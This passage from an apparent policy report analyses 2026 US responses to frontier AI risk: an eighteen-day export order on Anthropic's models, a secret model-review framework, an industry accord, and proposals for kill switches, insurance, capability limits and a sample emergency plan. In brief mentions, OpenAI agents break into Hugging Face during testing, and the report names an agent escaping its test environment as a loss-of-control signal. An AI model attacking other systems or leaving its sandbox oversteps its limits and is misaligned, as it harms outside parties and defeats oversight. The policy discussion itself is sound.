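Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the overreaction on a lack of preparation. He told Politico that the Trump administration had not hired the experts it needed because it had dismissed the risks, and that it ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) summarizes these remarks. Khan also said the government's actions had caused an almost complete moratorium on new releases. That was an exaggeration, since OpenAI's restricted launch lasted about two weeks.

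Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, gave an example of the missing preparation in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In January 2025, Trump rescinded a Biden order that would have had the Commerce Department collect developers' results from attempts to make powerful models misbehave. With a year of such results, officials might have known how Fable's safeguards compared with those of other models.

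Stamos compared the order with the Federal Aviation Administration grounding a Boeing plane. In that case, Boeing knows which rule is at issue and what it must do to get the plane flying again, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Stamos accepted that rules might be justified, but wanted them to address a model's ability to produce complete, working attacks, since many models could already find individual flaws.

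Stamos added that officials may have panicked over a technical report they did not fully understand, or may have wanted to punish a company they disliked. The Pentagon dispute and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the order make the second explanation plausible. The limit on GPT-5.6 is evidence against that explanation, because Trump's circle was on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI's milder treatment doesn't settle the matter, since OpenAI agreed to the government's request and Anthropic had refused one.

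The order's defenders can point to what officials knew on June 12. Anthropic had said for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for the public. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5, and a major investor in Anthropic was now warning that the safeguards had a flaw. Mayer Brown doubted the order's legal basis but accepted that the reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual grounds for concern. If the flaw had been as serious as officials feared, waiting a week for a careful study could have let criminals or foreign spies attack banks and power grids.

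This is a good argument for acting that evening, and officials did act as fast as almost any automatic rule would have, but it is a weaker argument for the order they issued. Anthropic could stop serving Fable 5 at any time because it had never published the weights, so a ban of a few days on Fable 5 alone would have dealt with the immediate danger. CAISI could have used those days to check whether other models produced the same results. Anthropic had already made that comparison by the evening of June 12, so the check can't have taken long.

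Kessler said in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a congresswoman asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. He did not describe any test that CAISI had run on Amazon's finding before the letter went out. Unless CAISI ran one, the government acted without the information that is supposed to justify giving it discretion.

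Defenders also point to how quickly the order ended. It lasted eighteen days, which is very short for federal regulation. A Commerce Department spokesman said the department had worked diligently for "just two weeks" to protect both security and American leadership in AI. But the original letter had no end date, and the speed owed much to both sides having reasons to settle. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and badly needed a settlement, while the government had reason to fear that a long ban would damage confidence in American AI. A smaller company with less to offer might have waited much longer.

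### The order on the three tests

The order was disproportionate, even given what officials knew at the time. A brief halt to Fable 5 while CAISI examined the report would have been a reasonable precaution. Instead, the department restricted both models indefinitely and barred people from allied countries as well as China and Russia. It also cut off vetted defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did. The limit on GPT-5.6 was better designed, because it came before the launch and let some organizations use the model from the start. But officials gave no public reason for choosing those organizations or that number.

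Anthropic could not have foreseen the order from the government's public conduct. The administration had announced in 2025 that it would scrap controls on model weights, had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before the letter, and had not objected to the launch. The order made later threats much more believable. Companies now know that the government will act but can't tell what would prompt it to, so they have more reason to stay on good terms with officials than to build any particular safeguard. A policy adviser who works with the leading laboratories told Politico that they seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

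The order was legally easy to reverse, and Lutnick ended it with a letter after 18 days, far sooner than officials ended the gain-of-function pause of 2014. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few depended on it. Stamos thought a similar order against the widely used Claude Opus 4.8 would have brought down company systems around the world.

The damage to allies' trust will probably last longer. Some foreign organizations had been counting on Mythos to protect important systems, and when the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government to arrange access for its international partners. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to develop its own AI.

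The US government shares this fear of dependence. A week before the letter, Trump had signed a memorandum requiring national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they relied on. As Hendrix noted, the government then made Anthropic disable AI systems that America's allies relied on. Foreign companies can protect themselves by keeping in reserve an openly published model, which nobody can switch off remotely, and many of the best such models are Chinese.

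## Preparing for the next surprise, July to December 2026

When the Commerce Department lifted its order on Anthropic's models, federal agencies had a month left to finish the voluntary review procedure that Trump had called for in early June. They met the August 1 deadline, but the White House kept the result private. In the autumn, six companies signed a nonbinding safety accord, and Trump appointed a task force to work out what the federal government should do about AI. A draft order to create an industry self-regulator stalled.

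### The review framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, staff from a larger group of companies went through the final version at the White House. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) names Meta and Nvidia among them.

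Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke anonymously about those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day government review, a model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, so no single office would be responsible.

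Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Tests on a nearly finished model are more accurate, because further training can change what a model can do. But testing this late leaves little time to fix a problem, and by then the developer may have used the model internally for months. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so a review just before release would probably not have prevented the attack.

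CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found that it was still unreleased on October 13, and it appears to have remained so through early December. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

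British government testers helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If developers are not allowed to show unreleased models to allied governments, they lose skilled testers, and those governments lose time to prepare their own defenses.

Conner's title calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although taking part is voluntary. The description is plausible because the Commerce Department reserved the right to repeat what it did in June, so a company that skips the review knows officials could still force its model offline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that officials did not brief would have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms.

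### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework does not apply to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios reports that the framework explicitly avoids restricting open models once developers have released them.

There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. Open models do not yet match the best closed ones, and many of the strongest open models come from China, where developers have little reason to submit them to the US government. A review might therefore delay American open models while Chinese ones spread freely. Small companies and researchers also depend on open models because they can run and modify them cheaply.

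A review before release is most valuable when nobody can reverse the release, as with an open model. If open models trail closed ones by several months, an ability that officials restrict in a closed model this winter may be free to download by next autumn. The restriction would then just delay access, which is useful only if defenders use the time to fix flaws.

An open model is also harder to judge, because attackers can remove its safeguards. A closed model can pass a review because its filters work, but reviewers would have to ask whether an open model is safe without any safeguards, and a very capable one might never pass.

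### Can a secret plan be credible?

According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. A test of hacking ability might use software flaws that only an intelligence agency knows about. Even harmless test questions lose their value once public, because they end up in training data and a model can then score well from memory. A published threshold would show foreign governments which abilities worry the United States most and show developers how to stay just below it.

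These are good reasons to hide the tests and perhaps the threshold, but much weaker reasons to hide who makes the decision, how long it may take and what a company can do if it disagrees. In US bank regulation, the capital thresholds and their consequences are public, but examiners' ratings of individual banks are confidential. Trump's June order likewise made the benchmark and the threshold classified, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which expresses a preference but includes no security reason for it.

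A secret plan can be credible to the few companies that have read it, since they know what officials will ask for. Other developers have to guess, so the plan can hardly influence how they prepare. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials follow it. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules so that the public would notice when a policymaker broke them. If officials clear one company's model in ten days and hold another's for thirty, outsiders cannot tell whether the rules required it, and after the quarrels with Anthropic, many will suspect that the first company was on better terms with the White House.

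In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarizes their argument that secrecy strengthens the largest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

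Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the text in August and sued four federal agencies on September 1. The group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

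The government soon handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) describes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* as almost entirely redacted. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

A compromise would be to publish the procedure and keep the tests classified. Smaller developers would then at least know what the government expected of them, and someone with a security clearance, such as an inspector general, could report every year on whether officials had followed the procedure.

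### An accord, a task force and a stalled regulator

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order for a self-regulatory organization covering companies that make state-of-the-art models. Officials circulated the draft within the administration, but it went no further.

The best-known American body of this kind is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which most US securities brokers have to join. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC must approve its rules and can hear appeals against its penalties. An equivalent for AI could hire specialists at industry salaries and update its tests without waiting for Congress. But the largest developers would have the most influence over its rules, and unless the law made membership compulsory, a developer could leave as soon as a rule became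 expensive.

The administration settled for a looser, voluntary agreement. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centered on independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but thought it left important questions unanswered.

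In early October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton has experience with improvised regulation because he chaired the SEC when it published the DAO report and sued Telegram and Ripple.

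The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine the federal government's responsibilities, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the end of January 2027. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) says the members will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

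On December 3, the task force's leaders and the six companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

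The deadlines make the accord more credible, because people can check in January whether each company has an auditor. But a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty, and officials in the gain-of-function cases repeatedly missed their own. The deadlines also cover only preparation and don't settle what the government would do if an auditor found a dangerous ability.

### Four designs for the next response

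Several designs would fill part of this gap. They differ in what sets them off and who acts.

| Design | Trigger | Action | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing capacity built early | A developer prepares to release a model | Government tests, including tests for biological and open-model risks | CAISI tests; other officials act on the results | Not specified |
| Disaster insurance, modeled on terrorism cover | A certified disaster | Insurers pay, and the government shares very large losses | Treasury secretary | Yearly cap; the law expires unless Congress renews it |
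| A kill switch required by law | Conditions that the developer sets out beforehand | Developer shuts the model down | Developer | Not specified |
| Agreed limits on capability | A model reaches the next limit | Developers go no further without adequate safeguards | Not settled | Developer shows that its safeguards are adequate |

#### Testing capacity

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the government should build its model-testing capacity before it needs it. They expect three kinds of surprise that will be harder to handle than Mythos: a model that helps people make biological weapons, a dangerous open model, and a shortage of AI chips that affects the military.

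Mythos was fairly easy to deal with because defenders could use it to find flaws and fix them within weeks. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer, and officials cannot take back open models or exported chips. In each case, a government that starts preparing on the day of the surprise may have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that a company may not tell the government it has found a dangerous biological ability in its next model if it expects an arbitrary response. The June order, which followed a report from one of Anthropic's investors, made companies more likely to keep quiet.

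They propose expanding CAISI and writing tests for open models on the assumption that attackers will remove the safeguards. They also want defenses that work whichever model causes the danger, such as checks on synthetic DNA orders and monitoring for new pathogens. They favor legislation in the long run but think officials should begin without it.

Skeptics such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen regard most of these dangers as hypothetical, so they see the spending as wasteful. Leicht and Phillips-Robins reply that even Sacks, a leading opponent of AI regulation, conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were fairly real. A more serious objection is that better tests do not determine how officials should respond to a bad result. CAISI could have shown in June that other models had the same abilities as Fable 5, but someone would still have had to decide whether that made the danger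 smaller or larger.

#### Insurance

Terrorism insurers price disasters that have happened rarely or never. They cannot rely on past claims alone to estimate how often attacks will occur, so they work through scenarios. An insurer might calculate the damage from a large truck bomb at a particular address and limit how much property it covers nearby. Insurers could apply the same method to a list of possible AI disasters and charge more to developers with weak safeguards.

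The United States already has a government backstop for terrorism losses, which Congress created in 2002 after insurers withdrew from the market. The Treasury secretary must first certify that an event was an act of terrorism, in consultation with two other cabinet members. If the industry's losses pass $200 million in a year, each insurer pays a deductible of 20 percent of its premiums for the covered kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80 percent of the rest. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million, and the government would pay $400 million of the remaining $500 million. The program has a yearly cap of $100 billion and expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it.

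The federal terrorism insurance program has an exact formula for sharing losses, but the Treasury decides whether an attack qualifies. It has never certified one, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. An AI version would need a clearer definition of a disaster for companies to rely on it.

Pricing is an even larger problem. If a model might cause $100 billion in damage, the expected annual loss is $10 million at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, but $1 billion at 1 in 100. Nobody can currently tell which figure is closer. A regulator could still require insurance and learn something from what insurers ask about safeguards before selling it. But insurance would not stop a disaster in progress, and no payment could make up for a pandemic.

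#### Kill switches

A law could require developers to be able to turn their models off, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. The bill would also have required developers to describe in advance the conditions for a full shutdown and to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's system for halting its research models within 35 seconds suggests that fast shutdowns are technically feasible, at least for models on a company's own servers. But somebody still has to decide when to use a kill switch. Anthropic could turn its models off quickly in June, and the dispute was over whether it should have had to. A shutdown also does not affect stolen or published copies. For a model that hospitals or banks depend on, a sudden shutdown might do more harm than the flaw that prompted it, so a good law would require developers to be able to restrict particular functions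 as well as shut down the whole model.

#### Agreed limits on capability

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The proposal goes further than a company's own framework because rivals would accept the same limits.

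For a yardstick they suggested perplexity, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text consists of N tokens (words or parts of words), and the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to 1/5, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, changes gradually, and does not depend on guessing which dangerous tasks to test.

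Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could spread a model's probabilities more evenly over the possible next tokens. The model's first choice would stay the same, so it could be just as useful, but its higher perplexity would make it look weaker.

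Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. This can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so developers could keep improving their models without breaching the limit. A limit on perplexity could therefore encourage the kind of training that OpenAI had paused in August over safety concerns.

Developers could combine several measures, which would be harder to game but also harder to agree on. Someone would have to verify each company's results, and a developer outside the agreement could exceed every limit. The idea is still worth pursuing because it addresses the collective action problem that led Anthropic to withdraw its general promise to pause.

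### What rehearsals can improve

Axios reported in October 2026 that AI laboratories had been rehearsing what they would do after a disaster. Other fields have used such exercises for decades, with mixed results.

Boston's hospitals had practiced for mass casualties before the marathon bombing in 2013. More than 260 people were injured, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. The exercises probably helped, but Boston was also lucky that several major trauma centers were close to the finish line and that medical staff were already there for the race.

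In other cases, exercises identified weaknesses that nobody fixed. In a 2019 exercise called Crimson Contagion, the US health department and twelve states practiced responding to a fictional flu pandemic that began in China. Participants were unsure which agency was in charge and foresaw shortages of protective equipment. COVID-19 exposed both problems months later. In Manchester, England, a 2016 exercise for a terrorist attack overwhelmed the police officer responsible for coordinating the response. The same thing happened a year later, when a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena.

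Disasters are rare, so researchers can seldom compare real responses with and without an earlier exercise. Many studies ask participants how confident they feel, which is weak evidence of how they would perform. The examples suggest that practice helps most when the same people later do the same tasks, as surgeons and nurses do. They also suggest that finding a fault achieves little unless someone has the money and authority to correct it.

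A laboratory can usefully practice halting a model or alerting its customers. It should also rehearse with the government, since officials and Anthropic later disagreed about what the government had asked for in June. An annual joint exercise would at least show whether each side knew whom to call and what that person could decide.

### A one-page plan for one surprise

The following plan is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that a popular model, running on its American developer's servers, turns out to help people with little training make a biological weapon. Congress would have to give officials the powers the plan requires.

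| Element | Terms | Earlier failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The government publishes the plan but keeps the test questions secret | Most companies have not seen the August framework |
| Signal | The developer's own test reaches its published threshold, or two approved outside testers report the same danger. The developer must tell CAISI within 24 hours. | California did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face |
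| First hold | For up to ten days, only vetted users can get answers on a published list of biological topics. Everything else stays available. | The June order took two entire models away from everyone |
| Confirmation test | CAISI and an outside laboratory each run a prepared test within seven days, on this model and on older public ones | Officials published no such comparison before the June order |
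| Decision | A named official outside CAISI chooses a measure from a fixed scale and gives written reasons | NIH both funded risky research and decided which projects to refer for review |
| Appeal | Three experts with security clearances rule within five days, while the measure stays in force | The SEC took 17 months to answer Coinbase's petition |
| Expiry | A measure lapses after 30 days. Two agencies can renew it once, for another 30, if they publish their reasons. | The first federal gain-of-function pause lasted 38 months |

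The test result determines which measures the official can choose:

1. If the model adds nothing to what older public models already offer, the hold ends that day.
2. If testers cannot rule out serious help, the limits on biological topics continue while the developer improves its filters.
3. If testers confirm serious help and can still get past the filters, the developer suspends public access but keeps the model available to vetted researchers.
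4. If someone has stolen or published the weights, the government warns companies that sell synthetic DNA and begins the health measures it has prepared.

Suppose two testers raise the alarm on a Monday. By Tuesday evening, ordinary users can no longer get answers on the listed topics. The following Monday, CAISI finds that three older models give the same help, and the hold ends. Because of the false alarm, biology students and some researchers have gone about six days without those answers, while other customers have noticed nothing.

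If the danger is real, officials can restrict the model for at most 70 days on one alarm, including the first hold and the renewal. They need a new failed test to continue after that. If CAISI misses its seven-day deadline, the outside laboratory's result stands. The hold ends on the tenth day only if neither CAISI nor the laboratory has finished. This limits the risk that a dangerous model returns because an office was slow.

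The earlier break-even model roughly shows when the ten-day hold is worthwhile. A day of unchecked harm is again assumed to be ten times as bad as a day of full restriction, but a day of the partial hold is only a tenth as bad as a day of full restriction. If improvising a response would take 20 days, the hold is better if at least 0.5 percent of alarms are real. If officials can improvise in a single day, as they did in June, that share rises to 9.1 percent. Speed is then a weak argument for the plan, and its narrow scope and definite end are better ones. The calculation leaves out these advantages because it is based on the assumption that improvising officials never restrict something harmless.

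#### Surprises the plan would miss

Most of this plan would not work for an open-weight model, because its developer could not impose the hold or suspend access. Only the fourth measure would help. The same is true of a foreign developer that ignored the order, although officials might be able to make American cloud companies stop hosting the model.

The plan also covers only one kind of ability. A model that was extremely good at manipulating people would not trigger the signal, just as a run on deposits did not register in Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio. A model that behaved badly without any new skill would not trigger it either. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during testing, before there was a public release for an official to suspend. A separate plan for loss of control would need a different signal, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and would have to halt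 the developer's internal work.

A developer might also avoid the signal by not looking for the danger. The outside testers reduce this risk if they have access to the model and can report what they find without losing their contracts. They could still miss an ability that appears only when someone combines the model with specialized biology software.

Officials would have to improvise in all these cases, but the law could still limit how they do so. For example, it could make any emergency order on an AI model lapse after 14 days unless officials publish their reasons and name a condition for lifting it. Officials could still respond to something nobody had listed, and a company in Anthropic's position would know the order's expiry date on the first evening.
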